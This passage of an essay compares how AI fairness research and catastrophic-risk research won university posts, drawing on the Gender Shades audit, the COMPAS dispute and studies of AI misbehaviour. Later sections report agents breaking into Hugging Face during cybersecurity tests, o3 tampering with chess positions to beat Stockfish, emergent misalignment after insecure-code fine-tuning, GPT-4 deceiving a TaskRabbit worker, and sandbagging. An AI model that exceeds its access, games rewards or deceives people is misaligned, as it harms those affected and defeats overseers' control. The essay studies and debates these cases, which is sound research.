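Many papers have authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also divided the credit for each paper. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. By this count, the universities produced 438 papers and the companies 255, giving the universities nearly two-thirds of the total.

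Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. The companies' lead was probably larger than the data show, because the data left out an OpenAI paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Citations reflect the fame of a company's products as well as the quality of its ideas, and academics who study a company's model will usually cite the paper that introduced it. Even so, it looks like universities do much of the work in this field and companies do more to set its direction.

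The category is too broad to show what share of catastrophic-risk research comes from universities. It includes research on ethics and bias, which came almost entirely from the universities and so raises their total. It also leaves out independent non-profits, which do much of the work on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Universities still appear to produce a large share of technical safety research, but their share of catastrophic-risk research in the narrow sense is uncertain and probably smaller.

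### From papers to posts

None of these studies counted jobs. A paper with a Stanford address may come from a tenured professor, a doctoral student or a visitor on a one-year grant, and the databases treat all three alike, which can be misleading. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, for example, published for nineteen years, though almost none of them had a permanent post. The number of FAccT papers likewise doesn't show how many of their authors have permanent posts.

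A useful count would start from job advertisements or departmental staff lists and record whether each post was permanent and what the person was hired to study. The field of study would be hard to establish, because an advertisement for a professor of "AI safety" might attract people who work on robust image classifiers, hate speech or the control of future systems, and the department might be willing to hire any of them.

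Computing departments do now hire some people in or near the field. Transformer reported that David Krueger, who works on alignment, was a professor at the University of Montreal and that Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, was about to become one at Boston University. Kasirzadeh, who has written about both existential risk and AI ethics, is an assistant professor in the philosophy department and a software department at Carnegie Mellon. In autumn 2025 Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also worked at OpenAI, taught a graduate course on AI safety.

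These cases do well on the first three of the four tests. The professors hold ordinary academic posts, can supervise doctoral students, and can submit papers to the leading AI conferences. Students are also easy to find. Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science and that "academia is not hurting for students". Departments therefore have a reason to hire people who can teach it.

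It is more doubtful that universities will renew these posts and courses. Boston University could replace an interpretability researcher with someone who studies computer vision, and Harvard could drop a course when the professor who designed it wants to teach something else. Student demand might prevent this, but it is only a few years old. The appointments also favour the parts of the field that resemble ordinary machine learning. Someone who forecasts AI development or studies how governments might handle a loss of control can't easily apply for the same jobs, and the general AI conferences that now accept interpretability papers publish very little on either of those subjects.

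## Did it matter that fairness research dealt with harms already happening?

Fairness researchers could point to people whom software had already treated badly, while catastrophic-risk researchers were warning about systems that nobody had built. This may look like the obvious reason why universities gave one field a home and not the other. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Universities, funders and regulators favour research on harms that someone has already demonstrated.
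2. Fairness researchers could demonstrate such harms.
3. Catastrophic-risk researchers could not.
4. Fairness research therefore found a university home, and catastrophic-risk research did not.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a preference for demonstrated harm might be too weak to determine who gets hired. Good evidence supports the second premise, much of it from a single audit of commercial software.

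### The Gender Shades audit

In 2017 several large companies sold software that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Its faults could go unnoticed in tests on the standard collections of photographs, because about 80% of the people in one and 86% in another had lighter skin. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had unusually many women, and the portraits were public. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which they grouped into "lighter" and "darker". They avoided racial categories because these differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin colours.

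They then tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The error rates were:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the bottom row might have thought Microsoft's product was good enough to use on anyone. IBM's product got about 94 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women wrong, but only about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men.

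The European portraits were generally sharper than the African ones, which could have explained some of this, so Buolamwini and Gebru checked South Africa alone, where the portraits were good and skin types varied most. All of Microsoft's mistakes there were on darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not have been the whole cause, since the software's training photographs may also have lacked certain face shapes or styles of appearance.

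The companies received the results in December 2017, two months before publication. One of them, Microsoft, employed Gebru as a researcher at the time. *Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, though IBM's was still about 17%. The study also tested software from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and software from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5%. Neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

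This comparison suggests that naming the companies led them to improve their products. But nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so their products may have been improving too. Better guesses about gender also don't guarantee better results on other tasks. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-recognition programs on whether two photographs showed the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

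*Gender Shades* showed that a product was faulty, but not that it had injured anyone. The software mistook some female members of parliament for men in a test, which did them no harm. Readers had to infer that similar faults would hurt people once the police or employers used related software, but that inference proved easy to make.

### What identifiable victims supply

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his photograph with security footage of a thief. A civil-rights clinic at the University of Michigan's law school helped represent Williams in his lawsuit against the city, which settled in 2024. The case gave the law school unusually useful teaching material, which no argument about a future machine could have provided in 2020.

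Harms that have already happened also leave records, such as lists of the people a program rejected, which researchers can analyse. Journalists can build a story around one person, as they did with software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Agencies that receive complaints need expert advice. The EEOC heard from Barocas and Selbst in 2015, and Kamala Harris, then a senator, later cited *Gender Shades* in letters to the EEOC and two other federal agencies. A professor can describe this kind of demand to a dean or to a hiring committee outside the subject, and they will understand it.

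However, demonstrating a harm did not always lead to a university career. Gender Shades began as Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT, and the paper has more than 3,400 citations, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Yet both Buolamwini and Gebru went on to lead non-profit organisations. The paper also came too late to explain how the field's founders got their university posts.

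### Fields that study disasters before they happen

Officials sometimes put demonstrated harms first. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords view that fears of human extinction are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though the Lords still thought catastrophe possible. But putting demonstrated harms first is not a general rule at universities, which have long employed people to study disasters that had not happened.

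In 1967 the climate scientists Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm it by about 2°C. Temperature records showed no clear warming trend at the time. But their model used established physics, and meteorologists who used related equations to forecast the weather could check their forecasts the next day. The US government laboratory where Manabe and Wetherald worked moved to Princeton the following year and helped train the university's doctoral students.

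Nuclear strategists could study Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but never a war between two countries with nuclear weapons. They did much of their early work outside universities, at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that the US Air Force had set up. Universities later hired some of RAND's people. Albert Wohlstetter, one of its best-known strategists, became a professor at Chicago in 1964. This is an encouraging precedent for catastrophic-risk researchers, many of whom now work in non-profits.

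Pandemic specialists could learn from the 1918 influenza and from mathematical models of infection. A centre for defence against biological weapons opened at Johns Hopkins University in 1998, moved to Pittsburgh in 2003 and returned in 2017 as the Center for Health Security. Like the Future of Humanity Institute, it has received money from Open Philanthropy, but it belongs to a school of public health, which would teach epidemiology even without the grant.

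NASA pays astronomers at the universities of Arizona and Hawaii to search for dangerous asteroids. In 1998 it set out to find, within ten years, 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Nobody has seen one of that size hit the Earth, but craters prove that it happens, and astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994.

| Field, at an early stage | Past event | Basis for predictions | Government sponsor | University host |
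|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate projection, 1967 | No clear warming yet | Physics of heat and radiation | Weather service | Meteorology |
| Nuclear strategy, 1950s | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Known effects of the weapons, game theory | Armed forces | Political science, economics |
| Pandemic preparedness, 1990s | Influenza in 1918 and other epidemics | Models of infection | Health and defence agencies | Public health |
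| Asteroid detection, 1990s | Craters, the comet that hit Jupiter | Laws of motion | NASA | Astronomy |
| Catastrophic AI risk, 2015 | None on that scale | Mostly verbal arguments | Very little | Scattered |

A past event helped a field find a university home but wasn't essential, since climate modellers found one without it. A precise probability wasn't essential either. Universities hired nuclear strategists who could calculate what a bomb would do to a city but not how likely a war was. All four fields had some accepted science to build on, a government that wanted the answers, and a department that already taught the methods. In 2015 catastrophic-risk researchers had computer science as a possible home, but little accepted science to build on and little government demand for their answers.

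These four fields all succeeded, so a failure is more useful for judging which of their advantages mattered most. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny self-copying machines might one day consume the living world, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. Nothing like it had ever happened, there was no accepted model of it, and some leading chemists thought such machines impossible. The American government later spent heavily on nanotechnology, but mainly on materials, electronics and medicine. The study of grey goo never became a university subject, and Drexler later worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. His case suggests that heavy funding for a technology is not enough to establish a university field studying its speculative dangers.

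Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that AI also lacked people responsible for assessing warnings about it. He compared AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Engineers had warned the day before the launch that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail, and managers overruled them. But NASA and its contractor at least had people whose job was to assess the warning.

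Price mainly argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He used the risk of commercial flying, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from AI that threatens the species. If universities had allocated posts by this principle, the lack of a past catastrophe would have counted for much less. But philosophy and law departments look for people who can teach their students and publish in their fields' journals, rather than choosing which risk to reduce.

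### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Some fairness researchers think that warnings about extinction do harm by distracting people from the damage AI already does. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made this charge in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of real harm include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages. They argued that companies direct regulators towards imaginary dangers and then get away with weak promises, such as the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in 2023. Bender made much the same complaint in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*.

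A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which the AI Now Institute quotes at length, gave two other reasons. It argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that the idea also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The editors were reporting the frustration of many researchers, some of them in secure posts. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), who urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science", were professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, in the same university as the Future of Humanity Institute.

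*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that other threats were more urgent. It said that Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat and that catastrophic climate change had probably begun. It also argued that if the executives who signed that year's public statement on extinction really believed their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres immediately.

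*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Each step could be wrong. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. More investment also wouldn't necessarily reduce efforts to address present harms, because those harms can damage a company's brand. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, doubted that the two concerns compete, since work on AI's current problems could help prevent extreme ones.

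*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct evidence. It reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

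The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

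In the second experiment, one result pointed the other way. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, this difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). In the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check their earlier results, the ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

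These results are strong evidence against the idea that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. But participants saw the headlines only once, and the rating scales let them worry about everything, whereas a minister with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the finding for individuals but says that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes was more cautious than her paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce attention to present ones.

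Public attention to a field is a poor predictor of academic jobs in it. Hiring committees don't base their decisions on opinion polls, and the success of *Superintelligence* helped the Future of Humanity Institute raise millions of pounds but led to hardly any permanent posts. Attention can still affect jobs slowly, for example if students ask for new courses or a government starts a research programme. Experiments that measure opinions minutes after people read a headline can't detect these slow effects.

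The timing also limits how much the distraction charge can explain. Many fairness researchers already had permanent posts when warnings about extinction became front-page news in 2023. Since then, the warnings don't appear to have crowded out research on present harms at the main AI conferences. In Silva's counts, ethics papers roughly kept pace with the conferences' growth up to 2025, even as safety papers multiplied. Grants and policy may have followed a different pattern.

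### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

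Catastrophic-risk researchers had warned for years that a capable system might gain unauthorized access to reach its goal. A break-in at a software company is far less serious than mass death or a permanent loss of human control, but the third premise now needs qualification. The incidents also produced much of what victims of biased software had supplied, including records, press coverage and questions from officials. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September.

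If universities favor research on demonstrated harm, they should now become more willing to hire people who study failures like the AI attack on Hugging Face. The first detailed reports on that attack came from outside universities. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered the findings of OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research. This is probably in part because OpenAI held the records, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru had needed only public photographs and products that anyone could buy.

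Universities have not had time to hire in response to the July attack. North American departments usually advertise in the autumn for jobs that begin the following summer or later, so a post created because of the attack would probably not be filled before the second half of 2027. Computer security is the discipline most likely to take up the subject, because its professors already study break-ins and teach students to prevent them. They could hire someone who works on AI agents without accepting any argument about extinction.

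## Was fairness easier to test and measure?

In 2016 a fairness researcher could download the criminal records of several thousand people, calculate a computer program's error rate for each racial group, and prove a theorem about those error rates. Nobody could study AI systems that escape human control in the same way, because none existed. Fairness researchers therefore had a large advantage in departments that reward results other people can check. The advantage has shrunk since language models became capable enough for experiments on deception and reward hacking, though scientists disagree about how much those experiments show.

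### The COMPAS dispute

American courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. It turned a questionnaire and a criminal history into a score from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against black defendants.

For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The county used COMPAS scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. At the journalists' request, the sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched the scores to arrest and jail records by name and date of birth, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. After removing people with too short a record, they had 7,214 defendants. They treated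 any score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two middle rows. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS and was later renamed Equivant, relied on the last row. Black and white defendants with higher-risk scores were roughly equally likely to reoffend, so a judge had no reason to read the score differently by race. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias.

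The argument then moved to details that outsiders could check, since both sides used the same records. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* conceded one of the company's points, that some time intervals in a data file overlapped. The overlaps affected four of 10,985 defendants, and ProPublica said that removing them didn't change the result.

### Why the two standards conflict

Both sides' calculations were correct. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) named the two standards. Predictive parity, Northpointe's standard, means that flagged people are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. Error rate balance means that each group has the same false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders flagged) and the same false negative rate (the share of reoffenders missed). Chouldechova proved that a score can't meet both standards when the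 groups reoffend at different rates, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

Imagine two groups of 100 people. In each, the score flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 50 | 40 |
| Reoffenders whom the score flags | 30 | 24 |
| Everyone whom the score flags | 50 | 40 |
| Non-reoffenders whom the score flags | 20 | 16 |
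| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 16/60 = 27% |

The score disadvantages group A, though nobody designed it to. More people in group A reoffend, so the score flags more people there and also makes more mistakes. Because fewer people in group A don't reoffend, those mistakes affect a larger share of them.

The general formula takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR). For every correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

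FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a score has the same positive predictive value and false negative rate in two groups with different reoffending rates, its false positive rates must differ. A court could raise group B's false positive rate to 40% by flagging 60 of its members instead of 40. If 60% of those flagged still reoffended, 24 of the group's 60 non-reoffenders would be wrongly flagged. But the score would then catch 36 of B's 40 reoffenders and only 30 of A's 50, so the false negative rates would be 10% for B and 40% for A.

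The formula also shows that most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found came from the difference in reoffending rates. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for black ones, the white false positive rate would still have been only about 27%, against 45% for black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. The scores must be calibrated, so that among people with a score of 30%, about 30% reoffend in each group. Reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders. Scores can meet all three conditions only if they predict perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. They can come close to meeting all three only if prediction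 is nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The result holds for any method of assigning scores, so it applies to an experienced judge as much as to software.

Neither proof establishes which standard a court should use, and neither can correct the data. ProPublica counted arrests, and if the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing rather than crime.

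### A dataset that students could use

The dispute left behind a short theorem that students could extend and a public dataset, the Broward County records, which included known outcomes and was small enough to analyze on a laptop. A doctoral student could propose another definition of fairness, write an algorithm that satisfied it with as little loss of accuracy as possible, run it on the records and compare the result with earlier ones. A reviewer could check the proof and rerun the code. The records became one of the two datasets that FAccT papers reused most.

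*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits ProPublica's investigation with helping to drive research on algorithmic fairness, but also corrects an error in it. ProPublica had applied its two-year cut-off to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. Correcting the mistake hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates. The correction shows the value of sharing data, since an outsider was able to find the mistake three years later.

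Legal scholars used the case too. Melissa Hamilton analysed how the two sides had argued, including which kind of error each emphasised. Another law review article, *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), used ProPublica's records to examine whether COMPAS was fair to Hispanic defendants, who had received little attention in the original dispute. When a paper in *Science Advances* compared COMPAS with other ways of predicting reoffending, the company, Equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the paper was wrong to say the program used 137 inputs.

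The case also suited teaching. *Predicting Crime*, a free online notebook, takes students through ProPublica's calculations in code. A computing course at the University of Pennsylvania covered the dataset, and H2O's *Ethics and Governance of AI* (2019), an online course book, includes parts of Northpointe's defence as reading. A department could therefore add fairness to an existing statistics or machine learning course before hiring anyone for the subject.

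Raghavan was a doctoral student at Cornell when he worked on the theorem, and later became a professor at MIT. One career is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a technical result about fairness could count towards an ordinary faculty job in computing.

### Disasters that offer no trials

Suppose a company tests a system n times and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so the bound is about 3/n.

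After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. With a single trial, the approximation is no longer accurate, and the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 95%, so almost any rate remains possible.

An unprecedented catastrophe is even harder to test, because researchers can't lose control of a superhuman system as an experiment and then start again. Tests of today's systems are only a partial substitute. Repeated tests of the same model aren't fully independent, because they share its flaws, and the next model may behave differently.

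Someone who has no trials can try to calculate the risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified a problem with such calculations when the answer is very small. A report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance *if its argument is sound*. Write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

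In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own estimate. The assumed rate of flaws is reasonable. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

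Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could create a dangerous black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) later applied similar reasoning to the courts. It cites a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than the chance that any human argument contains an error.

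Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument can overstate a risk as well as understate it, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher.

A possible flaw in the argument matters less for AI, because the estimated risk is larger. Ord and colleagues note that if an argument puts the risk at 10%, a small chance of a flaw might change that to 10.001%, and Price observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". But no one has a tested way to arrive at those probabilities. Price replies that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that decision-makers often have to rely on expert judgment. That is a fair answer for a government that must act, but a doctoral student needs a result that examiners can check, and a probability based on judgment gives them little to check.

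### Turning worries into experiments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) addressed this difficulty by choosing problems "ready for experimentation today". Amodei and colleagues focused on accidents rather than superintelligence. In these accidents, a system did something harmful and unexpected instead of the task its designer had in mind. They described the accidents in standard machine learning terms, so a researcher could study them without taking a view on human extinction.

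For instance, *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) points out that a robot vacuum rewarded for each piece of dirt it collects could learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. Other researchers built simple simulated worlds to test for such faults. In one, described in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a program has to cross a room without changing its surroundings in a way it can't undo. Students could compare algorithms on this task much as others compared fair classifiers on the COMPAS records.

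A program in one of these simulated rooms has only a few possible moves, so its failures are weak evidence about a system that can write software or persuade people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) also compared three of the five problems with real cases and found important aspects that the categories didn't cover.

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that fears of systems deceiving people to protect their goals "would only be relevant in a fantasy world", according to Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*. Language models have since given researchers a way to test such fears. They can give a model a goal in ordinary words, connect it to a computer, and read both its actions and the reasoning it writes out.

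In a 2025 experiment, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research had models play chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, and let them issue commands on the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position of the pieces in 74% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. This is reward hacking in a setting where anyone can tell cheating from winning.

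The same year, Jan Betley and colleagues got a less expected result after training OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for code with insecure code and gave no warning. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as praise for enslaving humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent purpose of the code therefore seemed to matter, as well as the code itself.

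Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment, and others soon began to study it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked why it affects some questions more than others. They found that a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text), recorded before the harmful training, partly predicted how well aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but didn't find a strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. A student can work on ordinary scientific questions like these with models that anyone can download.

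### Are scheming researchers repeating the ape-language mistake?

Critics soon attacked the methods of the new experiments. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists taught sign language to apes and reported remarkable successes. One chimpanzee, Washoe, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs that amounted to repeated requests for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and funding for the subject collapsed.

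Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, saw similar faults in research on scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and took the danger seriously, so they were hard to dismiss as hostile outsiders. They mainly criticised the research for relying too much on anecdotes, using too few control conditions, having a weak theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models as having beliefs and desires without enough evidence.

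Summerfield and colleagues' examples are more persuasive than their analogy. In a famous story, GPT-4 lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get past a test meant to exclude computers, but a researcher had suggested using the site and done the browsing. In a study of sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, the experimenters had trained or told the models to answer wrongly. The results could therefore show only that models follow instructions. Summerfield and colleagues accepted the chess study's finding about o3, but even that study counted some unexpected moves as attempts to cheat when they might just have been bad moves.

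They also proposed a useful check, in which an experimenter could run a frightening test alongside a harmless version and compare the results. In the harmless version, a model is told to recommend one dessert, then given information suggesting that another is better. Nobody would call the model dangerous if it wavered. A model that wavers between finishing a task and obeying an order to shut down may be responding to conflicting instructions in the same way.

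As far as they could tell, none of the main studies offered as evidence of scheming had yet passed peer review. But they praised some of the work they discussed, including the emergent misalignment study for testing the conditions under which the effect appears. *Nature* published a version of that study in January 2026.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised experiments accepted much of this, but argued that controls matter less when a company claims that its model *always* follows its rules, because a single counterexample refutes the claim. The researcher still considered controls essential for estimating how often a model will misbehave in normal use. The argument is a good defence of deliberately contrived tests, provided that nobody cites them as evidence of what models usually do.

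He was less sympathetic to the complaint about language. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose betrayals on stage are no evidence of what he himself wants. But users mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant, so its apparent goals matter whatever produces them. Deception is also hard to define without mentioning beliefs, since a deceiver tries to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Summerfield and colleagues would accept the word "deception" if an experiment showed that the model represented the truth while saying something else.

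Too much caution can also be a mistake. Giorgio Gilestro, a neurobiologist at Imperial College London, describes a "mimicry trap", in which people accept that an unfamiliar being has done something intelligent but explain it away as imitation. He gives the example of Phillis Wheatley, the enslaved eighteenth-century poet. An observer determined to find only instruction-following could miss real scheming, just as an enthusiast could imagine scheming that isn't there.

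Some researchers would lower the standard of evidence because the possible harm is so large. Summerfield and colleagues replied that judging evidence by the importance of the conclusion encourages groupthink, though they accepted that fast progress sometimes justifies releasing a rough result early. The controls and careful counting they ask for are normal in experimental psychology. Catastrophic-risk researchers can now meet those demands, but in 2010 they had hardly any experiments to add controls to.

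### What measurement left out of fairness research

Being easy to measure also had a drawback for fairness research. Anyone with the COMPAS records could calculate false positive rates, but no one could use them to settle whether a county should jail people before trial because of a forecast. A student who needed a publication had good reason to choose a question that the available data could answer. This may help explain why early FAccT papers dealt mostly with unequal outcomes between groups and little with fair procedure.

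In the paper containing her proof, Chouldechova warned that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Selbst and four colleagues developed the objection in "Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems", presented at the 2019 conference. They argued that researchers often prove something about a piece of software but leave out the people around it. A risk score might treat two groups equally by some measure, but judges could follow it strictly for one group and overrule it for the other. The decisions would then be unfair even though the theorem about the score was correct.

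The mathematics was still useful despite this objection. Before 2016, a court could hope to buy a risk score that was fair in every sense. The proofs showed that it had to choose between standards of fairness, which gave lawyers and philosophers a precise question to argue about. The conference that published theorems also published Selbst's criticism of them. The narrowing was a shift in emphasis, and it probably affected computer scientists more than scholars in law and information schools.

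### Does measurability explain a delay or a lasting absence?

The timing fits well with the idea that testability mattered. Theorems and public data most helped the second wave of fairness researchers, who finished their doctorates after 2016. The surge in safety papers that Silva found after 2023 came once researchers had capable language models to work with, and most of those papers were on subjects suited to experiments.

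Measurability explains less about who had a university home at the beginning. Barocas and Selbst had built their argument on legal doctrine before the COMPAS story appeared. Catastrophic-risk researchers also had some problems with checkable answers. Orseau and Armstrong's proof about interruptible systems and the Berkeley work on off switches relied on mathematics, so neither needed a disaster to study. There could have been more such work before 2020 if more people had chosen to do it.

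Ease of testing also doesn't explain the Future of Humanity Institute's troubles at Oxford, which were mostly about administration and control. And although catastrophic-risk researchers can now run experiments, not all of the field has returned to universities. Transformer reports that many researchers still think they have to join a company to work on the most advanced models.

If a lack of data was the main obstacle, researchers who run controlled experiments on deception in language models should now find permanent posts about as easily as fairness researchers did a few years after the COMPAS data were published. Those who study how governments might respond to a loss of control over AI should still struggle to find posts, because better language models don't give them more past cases to study.

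## How much did reputation count?

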